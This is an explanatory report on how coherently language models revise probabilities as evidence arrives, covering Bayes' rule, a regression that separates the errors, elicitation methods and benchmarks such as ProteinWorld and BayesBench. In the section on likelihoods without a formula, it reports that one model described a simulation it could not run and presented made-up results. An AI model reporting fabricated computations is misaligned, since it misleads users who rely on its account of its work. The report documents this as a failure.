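# Do language models update probability estimates coherently as evidence arrives in sequence?

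## What it means to update a probability coherently

Updating a probability means revising it when new evidence comes in. A doctor who puts a patient's chance of an infection at one in four and then sees a positive test should raise that figure. Bayes' rule gives the exact new figure if the doctor knows how often the test comes out positive in people with the infection and in people without it. An estimate is coherent if it follows Bayes' rule and the other rules of probability.

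People now ask large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to weigh evidence that arrives in sequence, like lab results, news items and witness statements. How coherently the models update their estimates varies a great deal with the model and the way it answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered at once, while recent models that first wrote out intermediate steps computed the correct probability exactly in problems with a known answer. Writing out steps first, known as reasoning mode, makes such a difference that a result about "language models" in general is of little use without the model's name and the date.

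### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let C be a claim and E a piece of evidence. The prior, P(C), is the probability of the claim before one takes the evidence into account, and the posterior, P(C | E), is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E)

The awkward term is P(E), the overall chance of seeing the evidence. If one writes the same rule for the claim's being false and divides the first equation by the second, P(E) cancels:

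P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

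Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a claim, also written logit(p), is the logarithm of p/(1−p). *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) expresses the posterior on this scale as the sum of one term that depends only on the prior and another, the "weight of evidence", that depends only on the likelihoods. A step of a given size therefore represents the same strength of evidence wherever it starts. This is not true of percentage points, since evidence that moves an estimate from 50% to 65% moves an estimate of 98% only to 98.9%.

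Experimenters use this additivity to compare models that start from different priors. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) adds up each model's log-odds changes over as many as 16 pieces of evidence, starting from zero whatever the model's prior. It measures log-odds in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. After 16 pieces, Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off had moved an average of 4.37 decibans toward the true outcome, and Claude Opus 5 had moved 1.39. These totals would raise a starting probability of 25% to 47.7% and 31.5%, respectively. Determining which model came closer to the right amount also requires an exact posterior, which is the answer Bayes' rule gives in a task whose generating process is fully specified.

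### A worked example

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 25%, and several sources report on it, each right 65% of the time. A source supports the claim with probability 0.65 if the claim is true and 0.35 if it is false. Each supporting report therefore multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or 1.857, and adds 0.619 to the natural log-odds.

| Evidence so far | Odds | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
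| None | 0.333 | −1.099 | 25.0% |
| One supporting report | 0.619 | −0.480 | 38.2% |
| Two independent supporting reports | 1.150 | 0.139 | 53.5% |
| Three independent supporting reports | 2.135 | 0.759 | 68.1% |
| One supporting report and two copies of it | 0.619 | −0.480 | 38.2% |

Multiplying by 1.857 each time is correct only if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth of the claim is fixed, whether one source is right doesn't change the chance that another is. The reports can still be dependent when the truth is unknown. Here, one supporting report raises the chance that the next source will support the claim from 42.5% to 46.5%, because the claim has become more likely. Filbry and colleagues give the general rule for conditionally independent evidence. The posterior after any number of pieces is proportional to the prior times the product of all the likelihoods,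 and the posterior from each step serves as the prior for the next.

When conditional independence fails, Bayes' rule still holds, but the likelihoods must take the earlier evidence into account. The second report's likelihoods are its probabilities given the first report, if the claim is true and if it is false. For a pure copy both are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 38.2%. A report that partly shares a source with the first should move the estimate, but by less than an independent report would. In one version of the forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a language model estimates the likelihood of each new item given a summary of the earlier evidence. The summary leaves out the current probability so that the running estimate cannot influence the judgement of the new item.

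The example can illustrate the errors that experimenters test for. One supporting report should raise the estimate from 25% to 38.2%. An answer of 30% raises it too little, which is called conservatism, and an answer of 50% raises it too much, which is called over-updating. An answer of 65% repeats the source's reliability and ignores the 25% prior. This is an extreme case of base-rate neglect, which means giving the prior less weight than Bayes' rule requires.

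The order of the evidence should not affect the final estimate unless the order is itself informative, as when a later report corrects an earlier one. A report against the claim multiplies the odds by 0.35/0.65, so two supporting reports followed by a contrary one move the estimate from 25% to 38.2%, 53.5% and back to 38.2%. If the contrary report comes first, the estimate moves to 15.2%, then 25%, then 38.2%. If the final estimates differ, there is an order effect, either primacy (early items count for more) or recency (late items count for more). Copies of a report should not change the estimate either. An estimator who double counts by treating the two copies in the table as new evidence ends at 68.1%, which is thirty points too high.

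Finally, a coherent estimate should not be expected to rise or fall on average when the next report arrives. At 25%, a supporting report would raise the estimate to 38.2% and a contrary one would lower it to 15.2%. The supporting report has a 42.5% chance and the contrary one a 57.5% chance, so the weighted average of the two outcomes is 25%. The expected future probability equals the present one, which statisticians call the martingale property. Anyone who expects tomorrow's estimate to be higher should have raised today's, and several tests of language models rely on that idea.

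Some of these requirements are easier to test than others. Checking whether an update is the right size requires knowing the evidence's likelihood ratio. An experimenter can detect order effects or double counting just by running the model twice, the second time with the items rearranged or one of them repeated, and comparing the answers. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model uses the evidence, because a model that always answered 25% would pass them and would also show no drift.

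### A regression that separates the errors

A wrong posterior can come from mishandling the evidence or from mishandling the prior. To tell these apart, researchers fit a regression that goes back to the economist David Grether's experiments of 1980:

logit(posterior) = a × logit(prior) + b × log(likelihood ratio)

Bayes' rule is the case where both a and b equal 1. An estimator with b below 1 is conservative. At b = 0.5, one supporting report raises a prior of 25% to 31.2%, compared with 38.2% under Bayes' rule. An estimator with b above 1 over-updates, and b = 1.5 gives 45.8%. An estimator with a below 1 neglects the base rate. At a = 0.5 and b = 1 the answer is 51.7%, because the low prior gets only half its weight. Base-rate neglect pulls the prior toward 50%, so it lowers the answer when the prior is above 50%. With a prior of 75%, the same weights give 76.3%, compared with 84.8% under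 Bayes' rule.

A single answer cannot show which weight is wrong. An estimator with b = 1 and a of about 0.72 would also produce the 45.8% above, so the experimenter has to vary the prior and the evidence separately. At a prior of 50%, the prior log-odds are zero and the prior term vanishes. After one report, the over-updater then gives 71.7%, while the other estimator gives the correct 65%. For the same reason, a regression that gives the prior and the evidence a single shared weight cannot distinguish base-rate neglect from conservatism. In *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026) fitted that simpler form to 4,975 reasoning problems and several models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. It accounted for about 76% of the variation on average, so it describes fairly well how far the answers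 moved, but it does not show whether the models misweighted the prior or the evidence.

People depart from the standard of a weight of 1 on both the prior and the evidence. In *Belief Bias Identification* (2024), participants' weights averaged 0.681 on the prior and 2.196 on the evidence. Someone with those weights would answer 64.8% after a single report in the example. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) asked people for a probability after each signal in a series and likewise found that they put too little weight on the prior and too much on informative signals.

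When evidence arrives in sequence, the prior at each step already contains the earlier evidence, so an estimator that puts a weight a below 1 on the prior discounts the old reports again every time a new one arrives. One supporting and one contrary report should cancel and leave the estimate at 25%, but with a = 0.8 and b = 1 it ends at 30.4% if the contrary report comes last and 35.9% if the supporting one does. This recency effect comes from repeating base-rate neglect at each step. A constant b below 1, with a = 1, produces no order effect.

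Noise in the measured prior biases the estimate of a toward zero, so measurement error can look like base-rate neglect. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) describes an experiment that ran this risk because participants reported their own priors. The analysis therefore used the actual prior, which is free of reporting errors, as an instrument. Language models raise the same problem. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, and sampled several probabilities after each round of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a single case came from differences in the reasoning text. A single sample of a model's prior is therefore an unreliable input to a regression.

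The other mistake is to run the regression on raw probabilities. P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, cancels on the odds scale but not on the probability scale. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) proves that regressing a judgement on the base rate and the hit rate (how often the evidence appears when the claim is true) while omitting P(E) gives a biased weight on the prior. This bias can make it look as if the prior was neglected when it was not.

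### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster's probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another. Calibration measures how well they match observed frequencies, so claims that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% come true about 70% of the time. Filbry and colleagues call calibration "an external and orthogonal criterion", and it is easy to construct a forecaster who is coherent but not calibrated, or the reverse.

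Suppose a forecaster applies Bayes' rule flawlessly but believes the sources in the example are right 90% of the time, when they are right 65% of the time. She uses a likelihood ratio of 9, so one supporting report moves her from 25% to 75%, and two move her to 96.4%. She doesn't update on copies of a report she has already seen, her estimates don't depend on the order of the reports, and under her own probabilities she expects no drift. But only 38.2% of the claims she puts at 75% turn out to be true. Her estimates are coherent but badly calibrated, and comparing them with one another would not reveal the problem.

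In the opposite case, a forecaster answers 25% to every claim, whatever the sources report. If a quarter of the claims are true, he is perfectly calibrated. If he also accepts that the sources are right 65% of the time, he is incoherent, and his forecasts don't help distinguish true claims from false ones. Accuracy differs from both calibration and coherence because it is how close an estimate is to what happened. When a forecaster correctly gives claims a 38.2% probability, about 38 in 100 will come true, and in each of those cases the estimate will look inaccurate.

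One traditional argument for coherence, despite how little it guarantees, is that a bookmaker can sell an incoherent forecaster a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A more practical reason to care about coherence is that it can be checked even when nobody knows the correct answer. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) applied such a check to moral judgements and other questions without an agreed answer. It asked a model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior, then computed whether the posterior followed from the other two. By contrast, tasks with an exact posterior supply the prior and the likelihoods, so the coherent answer is also the correct one.

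### Reading a probability from a model

All of this assumes that the experimenter has a probability estimate from the model, which they can get in several ways. Researchers often call these estimates the model's beliefs. Atwell and colleagues use the word to mean elicited probability estimates and do not assume that these match anything inside the model. This report uses "belief" only in that sense.

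The simplest way to get a model's probability for a claim is to ask for it and take the answer, such as "38%", as its stated probability. This works fairly well for capable models. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each case. The cases came from kidney-disease screening, a game of hidden roles and the results of social science experiments. They then inferred the single degree of belief that best explained each model's answers about a case. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of that inferred belief, and in weak models it had far less. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a related test. If a model's choices still help predict the truth after accounting for its stated probability, the stated probability omits information that the model used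 in choosing. This is a separate question from whether the stated probabilities obey the probability axioms.

Stated probabilities cluster near 0% and 100%, which is a particular problem for studies of updating. A model that begins at 100% cannot go higher, however strong the next piece of evidence. The log-odds of 100% are also infinite, so analysts have to limit extreme answers, and their choice of limit can affect the results. Smolin and Wilder use a lower limit of 0.0001 in one of their calculations, and Filbry and colleagues use 0.000001 in one of theirs. On the log-odds scale, these limits are 9.2 and 13.8 from even odds, equivalent to about 15 and 22 reports from the example's sources.

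Other wordings help somewhat. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked for five candidate estimates with weights instead of a single number, and took the weighted average. The share of answers at the extremes fell by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points in all 15 configurations, which included Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In most configurations, however, the estimates also moved less in the direction of the evidence, by 13.7 points in the worst case. Atwell and colleagues asked a model how many times out of ten it would call a statement true, and also asked the direct question repeatedly with random sampling switched on.

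A second method uses token probabilities instead of asking the model to write a number. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and an experimenter with access to these probabilities can look up the one for an answer word. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) gave models an unfinished sentence about a favourite author and compared the probabilities of different names as continuations, with and without a preceding clue about the speaker's taste. They note that it is unclear whether these probabilities reflect whatever would guide a model's actions. When the answers are lettered options, a model may also favour an option because of its position in the list. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by repeating each question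 with the outcomes rotated through every position.

Stated and token probabilities can disagree, sometimes widely. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.3-70B statistics on mental health conditions among hospital staff inside and outside surgical wards. When a multiple-choice question asked for the chance that a given worker suffers from anxiety, the model put 99.96% probability on the correct answer, 11%. When it continued a conversation from the same statistics, it first picked out anxiety because of its high rate on surgical wards, and only then calculated that burnout (14.56%) was more likely than anxiety (10.54%). *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between the choice probabilities a model states and those its token probabilities imply.

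Whether a model appears to be conservative or to over-update can also depend on how its probabilities are extracted. Farmer and colleagues found that the size of their shared weight varied with the extraction method, although the general form of the relationship held.

A third method, used by He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) in *Martingale Score*, is to have a judge model such as GPT-4o read what a model wrote and score the confidence it expressed, from 0 to 1, at the start and end of its reasoning. He and colleagues considered both stated and token probabilities poorly calibrated, and argued that expressed confidence is closer to what a user takes away from an answer. The method works on free-form text that contains no numbers, but any quirk in the judge's scoring will look like a property of the model being tested. They repeated the scoring with several judges and got consistent results.

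### All at once or turn by turn

An experimenter can give a model evidence in a single prompt or over a conversation. In the single-prompt format, the model sees all the reports and answers once. To track how its estimate changes, the experimenter starts a new prompt for each added report, listing all the reports so far. In a conversation, the reports arrive in successive messages, and the model also sees its own earlier replies. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in both formats. Samanta and colleagues compared the formats on coin flips, using seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The smallest models' estimates followed visibly different paths in the two formats, and the difference shrank as model size increased.

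A conversation also lets a model see its previous estimate and keep to it. Filbry and colleagues therefore distinguish between asking questions in separate chats and asking them in the same chat. Separate chats test whether a single probability distribution could account for all the answers, while a shared chat is a weaker test of whether the model stays consistent with what is already in the chat. Jhang and Imran and colleagues elicited priors and posteriors separately for each model, so the model could not copy its earlier number.

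The same new evidence should move two equal estimates by different amounts if they rest on different amounts of earlier evidence. If every bias of a coin was equally likely at the start, one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a 50% chance of heads next time. One more head should raise the first estimate to 60% and the second only to 51.2%. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to measure how much weight a model gives its current estimate, expressed as a number of tosses. The test appends the same new tosses to different starting texts and measures how far the estimate moves. A record of 64 tosses should carry the weight of 64 tosses, and so should a one-line summary of its counts. Across nine open models of 8 to 397 billion parameters, the full record carried the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary between 9 and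 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a reasoning step first added the counts to the text, both forms carried the weight of between 58 and 67 tosses.

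## Tests with a known right answer

In the 1960s, psychologists began using bags of poker chips to score people's probability estimates against the exact posterior. Researchers now give language models similar tasks.

### Bags of poker chips

*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports the classic experiments with the bookbag-and-poker-chip task. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes an early run in detail. In that run, five University of Michigan students were given ten bags of 100 chips each. Some bags held mostly red chips and the rest mostly blue, in a 70–30 or a 60–40 mix, and the students knew both the mix and the number of bags of each kind. The experimenter picked one bag and drew 20 chips from it one at a time, putting each chip back. After every draw, the students gave the probability that the bag was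 mostly red.

With a 70–30 mix, each red chip multiplies the odds of a mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so 12 red chips and 8 blue ones are the same evidence as 4 red chips alone. Either sample should raise an estimate from 50% to 96.7%.

The students revised their estimates in the right direction but by much too little. Where Bayes' rule gave more than 99.9%, they answered between 80% and 90%. Four of the five gave answers for the 70–30 bags that would have been right for bags between 50–50 and 56–44. Their errors were regular enough that a single number describes them fairly well. The students behaved as if they raised each likelihood ratio to a power below 1, and that power is the weight b on the evidence in Grether's regression.

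People may have been conservative because they dislike answers near the end of a scale. Edwards reports a follow-up with 15 students that tested this. Five showed their probabilities by dividing 100 washers between two pegs, and their powers ranged from about 0.15 to 0.31. The other two groups gave odds, which have no upper limit, and their powers were 0.31 and 0.35. The scale therefore accounts for only a small part of the conservatism. The washer group treated the 70–30 bags as if they were 55–45 bags, which would turn the 96.7% above into 69%.

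Researchers have since replicated conservatism in many situations, as *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* notes. But Phillips and Edwards found that it shrank as each chip became less informative, and Edwards reported that people updated too much when the evidence was nearly uninformative. So the strength of the evidence an experimenter chooses can partly determine whether people update too little or too much.

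It also matters whether a test asks for a choice or a probability. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) gave language models several human experiments of this type, with some prompts that allowed reasoning and others that prohibited it. In one sample prompt, Cage A holds four balls marked N and two marked G, and Cage B holds three of each. A ten-sided die selects Cage A with a 30% chance, six draws produce three of each letter, and the model has to say which cage they came from. The exact posterior for Cage A is 23%, so the right choice is Cage B. But a model that considered only the die or only the balls would also choose Cage B. Asking for a probability on this trial would distinguish these models from one that used both.

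### What small models expect of a coin

A coin of unknown bias is a slightly harder problem than a bag, because the bias could be anything from 0% to 100% heads. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used this problem to test small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2. They read the token probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly, so the models could not reason first.

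Before seeing any flips, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. Gupta and colleagues measured this with 50 prompts, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". They then added a sentence stating how often the coin landed on heads. The base models, which have had no training in following instructions, mostly kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80% regardless of the stated figure. The instruction-trained versions did somewhat better, mainly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%.

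Actual flips had much more effect. As few as three in the prompt brought the models noticeably closer to the right distribution, although even 100 did not bring them all the way to it. Gupta and colleagues concluded that flips influence the models more than an explicit statement of the bias does.

A coherent estimator who believes the statement about a coin's bias should rely on it and ignore the flips. If a coin is known to land on heads 20% of the time, no run of flips should change the estimate for the next one. The base models made almost no use of the statement even before the first flip, when it was the only evidence about the coin, so treating it as unreliable would not fully justify their estimates.

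Gupta and colleagues attributed most of the remaining error to the models' starting priors and judged the updating itself to be broadly Bayesian. Their own follow-up complicates this. They showed the models 100 flips from a coin that switched from 75% heads to 25% heads halfway through, and compared the models' estimates with a running count that fades:

heads ← γ × heads + 1 if the flip is heads
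tails ← γ × tails + 1 if the flip is tails

The estimate is the heads count divided by the total. If γ equals 1, every flip counts equally and the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating. If γ is below 1, older flips count less, and the combined weight of past flips levels off at the equivalent of 1/(1−γ) flips.

The best-fitting discount factor, γ, was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.47 for its instruction-trained version and 0.91 for the instruction-trained Mistral 7B. Across the eight models that Gupta and colleagues fitted, γ corresponds to a memory of only 1.4 to 11 flips, although they call it "a slight discount factor". By comparison, the larger open models that Li and colleagues tested in 2026 gave a record of 64 tosses the weight of at least 20 tosses.

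Some forgetting is reasonable when a coin has changed, so these fits do not show how the same models would treat a fixed coin. But if Llama 3.1 8B also had a γ of 0.88 on a fixed 20% coin, its estimate would keep varying by about ten percentage points in either direction, no matter how many flips it had seen. That might help explain why 100 flips were not enough.

Model size made little difference to how well the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, learned from coin flips. The 12-billion-parameter model often did worse than the smaller ones.

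### One hundred flips in BayesBench

Samanta and colleagues repeated the coin task in mid-2026 with their seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, all of them instruction-trained. Each conversation delivered 100 flips, one per message, from a coin with a true bias of 25%, 50% or 75% heads. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the exact probability of heads on the next flip is

(1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far)

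Seven heads in ten flips therefore give 66.7%, and 25 heads in 100 give 25.5%.

The models usually moved their estimates in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Small models often stayed too close to 50%, while large ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100% when the exact answer was still moderate. The larger models did distinguish the three coins more clearly.

When Qwen 2.5 3B received one flip per message, it missed the exact answer by an average of 26.4 percentage points, while always answering 50% would have missed by an average of less than 20. The model's average error fell to 15.3 points with ten flips per message and was 18.2 with all 100 in one message. Counting cannot have caused these errors, because each question included the running totals of heads and tails.

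The over-updating in the larger models is harder to interpret, because some of it could come from how the models chose an answer rather than from misjudging the coin. The prompt told the model to "Predict the next flip" and to respond with only A or B, and Samanta and colleagues took the token probability of the letter for heads as the model's estimate. But the way to predict the most flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is to say "heads" every time. A model that estimated the bias perfectly and then picked the likelier side would be recorded as estimating 100% heads. Asking the same models to state a percentage would help to separate the two explanations.

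### From a user's type to a user's rating

In a second BayesBench task, the model sees a new user's ratings of 50 films one at a time. This task adds a step, because the model has to both infer the user's type and predict the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues constructed four types of viewer, such as fans of dark thrillers and fans of family films, from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They replaced titles and genres with labels like "Item 14" and "Feature D", so knowing about films didn't help.

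They scored the answers by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. On the scale in the table, 0 means an exact match and 100 means no overlap.

| Model | Distance from exact answer: user's type | Distance from exact answer: rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
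| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

In the Qwen family, each larger model was better than the last at inferring the type but worse at predicting the rating. When Samanta and colleagues told each model which type it had found most likely, some models predicted ratings better, but the gains were modest and uneven.

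Part of the gap comes from the design. The models saw each type's average rating for the 50 films, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distribution of ratings, which is why Samanta and colleagues describe the Bayesian reference as an upper bound. To prevent a simple lookup, the profiles also left out the film whose rating the model had to predict. A model that had identified the user's type therefore still had to estimate that type's rating from the film's feature labels.

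However, missing information cannot explain why the larger Qwen models did worse, because every model received the same profiles. A likelier cause is that they put nearly all their probability on one star rating, a problem that also makes the coin results hard to interpret. The exact answer spreads probability over several ratings, so a model that concentrates it on one scores badly even if that rating is the most likely. Consistent with this, the error in the average predicted rating generally fell or levelled off as evidence came in.

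Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 both date from 2024, and in these tasks they had to answer immediately with a single letter. The results cannot show how newer models update, or how much any model gains from reasoning first. The trend with model size also cannot substitute for a trend over time, because a 2026 model differs from a 2024 model in training as well as scale.

### Invented proteins

In 2026, Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, a test that imitates laboratory work on an unidentified protein. They ran it on models from 2024 and 2026, the newer ones with reasoning mode both off and on. The test has five invented worlds, each with eight proteins, eight attributes that differ between the proteins, and six possible experiments. In the simple version, an experiment reveals the exact value of one attribute. The attributes are normally distributed, and the prompt gives the prior and the mean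 and variance of each attribute for every protein. After each result, the model states a probability for every protein. Each protein is the true one in one run, for a total of 40 runs of up to six experiments.

Filbry and colleagues had a language model make up the names and drew the numbers at random, so no model could have met the answers in its training data. (Their paper also includes a game of 20 Questions and a set of betting tests, which check models against their own probabilities.)

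They scored the answers in two ways. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution m is from the exact posterior p:

KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p(protein) × log[p(protein) / m(protein)]

One score is zero if the two sets of probabilities match, and very large if the model gives almost no probability to a protein that is still possible. The other score compares the probability the model gives to the true protein with the probability given by an ideal agent that applies Bayes' rule and selects its own experiments. Each run continues with the experiment expected to give the most information under the current probabilities, so a bad update can also lead to a less useful experiment.

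With reasoning off, all five models' estimates were far from the exact posterior within a few experiments. By the end, the probability they gave to the true protein was more than 30 percentage points below the ideal agent's. This was true of the 2026 models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, as well as Qwen 2.5 32B and Phi-4 from 2024. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it the wrong probability, while the weaker ones did no better than guessing.

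A smaller example with four proteins shows the typical error. A measurement of −1.4657 was about 29 times as probable for a protein called Xylocorein as for one called Nebulase, and it effectively ruled out the other two. From equal priors, the exact posterior for Xylocorein is 96.7%. Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning off, gave it 64.3%, which means it gave the evidence about a sixth of its proper weight in log-odds. Four extra red chips from a 70–30 bag are almost equally strong evidence, and the students in the washer group would have answered about 69% in that case. The protein example is a single case, and Filbry and colleagues found that models without reasoning could also put too much probability on the leading protein.

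With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B gave 96.7%. Across the full set of simple worlds, the three 2026 models had a divergence close to zero regardless of how many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent throughout. In the example reasoning text, the model listed the proteins and their parameters, wrote down the formula for the normal density, evaluated it for each protein, and applied Bayes' rule. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes and answers cut off when the model reached its token limit. The models also used thousands of tokens rechecking correct results.

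### When the likelihood has no formula

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on one another in nonlinear ways, and the experiments give noisy readings that depend on several attributes at once. The probability of a result for a given protein is then an integral with no closed-form solution. Filbry and colleagues estimated it by Monte Carlo simulation to compute their reference answer, drawing 30,000 random examples of each protein and averaging the probability of the observed result.

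Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. With reasoning but no tools, it set up the problem correctly, recognised that the integral had no exact solution and proposed simulation. It then described a simulation it could not run and reported made-up results. In another attempt, when they told it not to simulate, it worked from the signs and averages of the attributes and ruled out two proteins that were still quite likely. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation with a million draws and came very close to the reference. The table shows its answers for one case with four proteins and two experimental results.

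| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

Which of the two failures is worse depends on the measure. The invented simulation is further from the reference by total variation distance (59 compared with 42 on the 0-to-100 scale). The other answer is much further away by Kullback–Leibler divergence (4.9 compared with 1.1), because it gives zero probability to two possibilities that are still open. This figure is finite only because Filbry and colleagues set a lower limit on a model's probabilities. Their measure suits a sequential task, since Bayes' rule can never raise a claim's probability once it is zero. But a few zeros may account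 for most of a divergence averaged over many runs, in which case the average reveals little about how good the other answers were.

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal agent across the whole hard version once it could use Python. Not all reasoning models invent the output of a simulation. Gemma 4 31B, for example, recognised that it could not run code and went straight to an approximation by hand.

### Evidence of unstated strength

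A near-exact posterior in ProteinWorld shows that a model can recognise a standard problem and do the calculation. The invented names prevent it from recalling an answer, but the method is in statistics textbooks, and the prompt supplies every number needed. Outside such tests, the model has to estimate for itself how much more probable a news report or a witness's hesitation would be if a claim were true than if it were false. ProteinWorld doesn't test this ability, so a model with a perfect score could still treat a rumour as strong evidence.

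Edwards proposed the same division of work in 1965. Human experts would judge how probable each piece of evidence was under each hypothesis, and a computer would combine their judgements by Bayes' rule. He thought people's weakness was in combining the evidence. In an unpublished study he cites, people who supplied their own likelihoods still drew overly cautious conclusions. Language models with reasoning and code now do the computer's part almost perfectly, but tests with stated likelihoods don't measure how well they do the expert's part, which is judging the likelihoods.

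*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model is told to use Bayes' rule to judge which of two urns a chip came from. The model is shown one chip, and then a simulated reporter draws another and announces its colour. The reporter tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model is not told this figure, so it has to decide how much weight to give the report.

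Suppose one urn is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is the reverse. A reporter who is truthful 80% of the time announces "red" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 if the urn is mostly red, and 0.38 if it is mostly blue. A report of "red" should move a 50% estimate that the urn is mostly red to 62%. It should move the estimate to 70% if the reporter is always truthful, and leave it at 50% if the reporter guesses at random. The size of the model's update therefore measures how much weight it gave the report.

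This result does not show whether the model's answer was right, because there is no single exact posterior to score it against when the strength of the evidence is left unstated. A model that has not been given the 80% figure cannot be expected to use it, and a move to 60% or 65% could be coherent for someone with different expectations about reporters.

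## Whether models use base rates

A model that judges the evidence correctly still reaches a wrong answer if its prior is wrong or it doesn't use the prior. In medicine, the prior is usually the base rate of a disease, meaning its prevalence among similar patients. Psychologists have studied how people neglect base rates since the 1970s, and researchers have since given language models many of the problems from those studies.

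### A positive scan for an unlikely fracture

*Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026) found some degree of base-rate neglect in many surgeons' answers to clinical scenarios. In one scenario, a patient may have broken the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. The base rate is 5%. A CT scan has a sensitivity of 85%, so it is positive in 85% of patients with the fracture. Its specificity is 75%, so it is negative in 75% of patients without the fracture and has a false-positive rate of 25%. Among 2,000 such patients, the expected results are:

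| | Positive scan | Negative scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| No fracture | 475 | 1,425 | 1,900 |
| Total | 560 | 1,440 | 2,000 |

The posterior after a positive scan is 85/560, or 15.2%. Equivalently, prior odds of 1 to 19 times a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.25 = 3.4 give posterior odds of 0.179. The fracture is about three times as likely as before but still improbable, because the many patients without a fracture account for most of the positive scans. A doctor who ignored the base rate and started from even odds would answer 77.3%, and one who mistook the sensitivity for the posterior would answer 85%.

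### How much people neglect base rates

In 1973, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people that someone had drawn a personality description at random from a set describing engineers and lawyers. One group heard that 70% of the descriptions were of engineers, and another heard 30%. The two groups gave similar probabilities that the person was an engineer. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge by representativeness, or how closely a description resembles a typical member of a group.

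Both groups read the same description, so dividing one group's posterior odds by the other's cancels the description's likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, the result must be (7/3)/(3/7), or 5.44, however informative the description is. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, averaged the original results with later replications and found a ratio of about 2. For descriptions that fitted an engineer, the average answers were 81% and 67%. In terms of Grether's regression, people gave the base rate a weight of about 0.4, so they underused it but did not ignore it.

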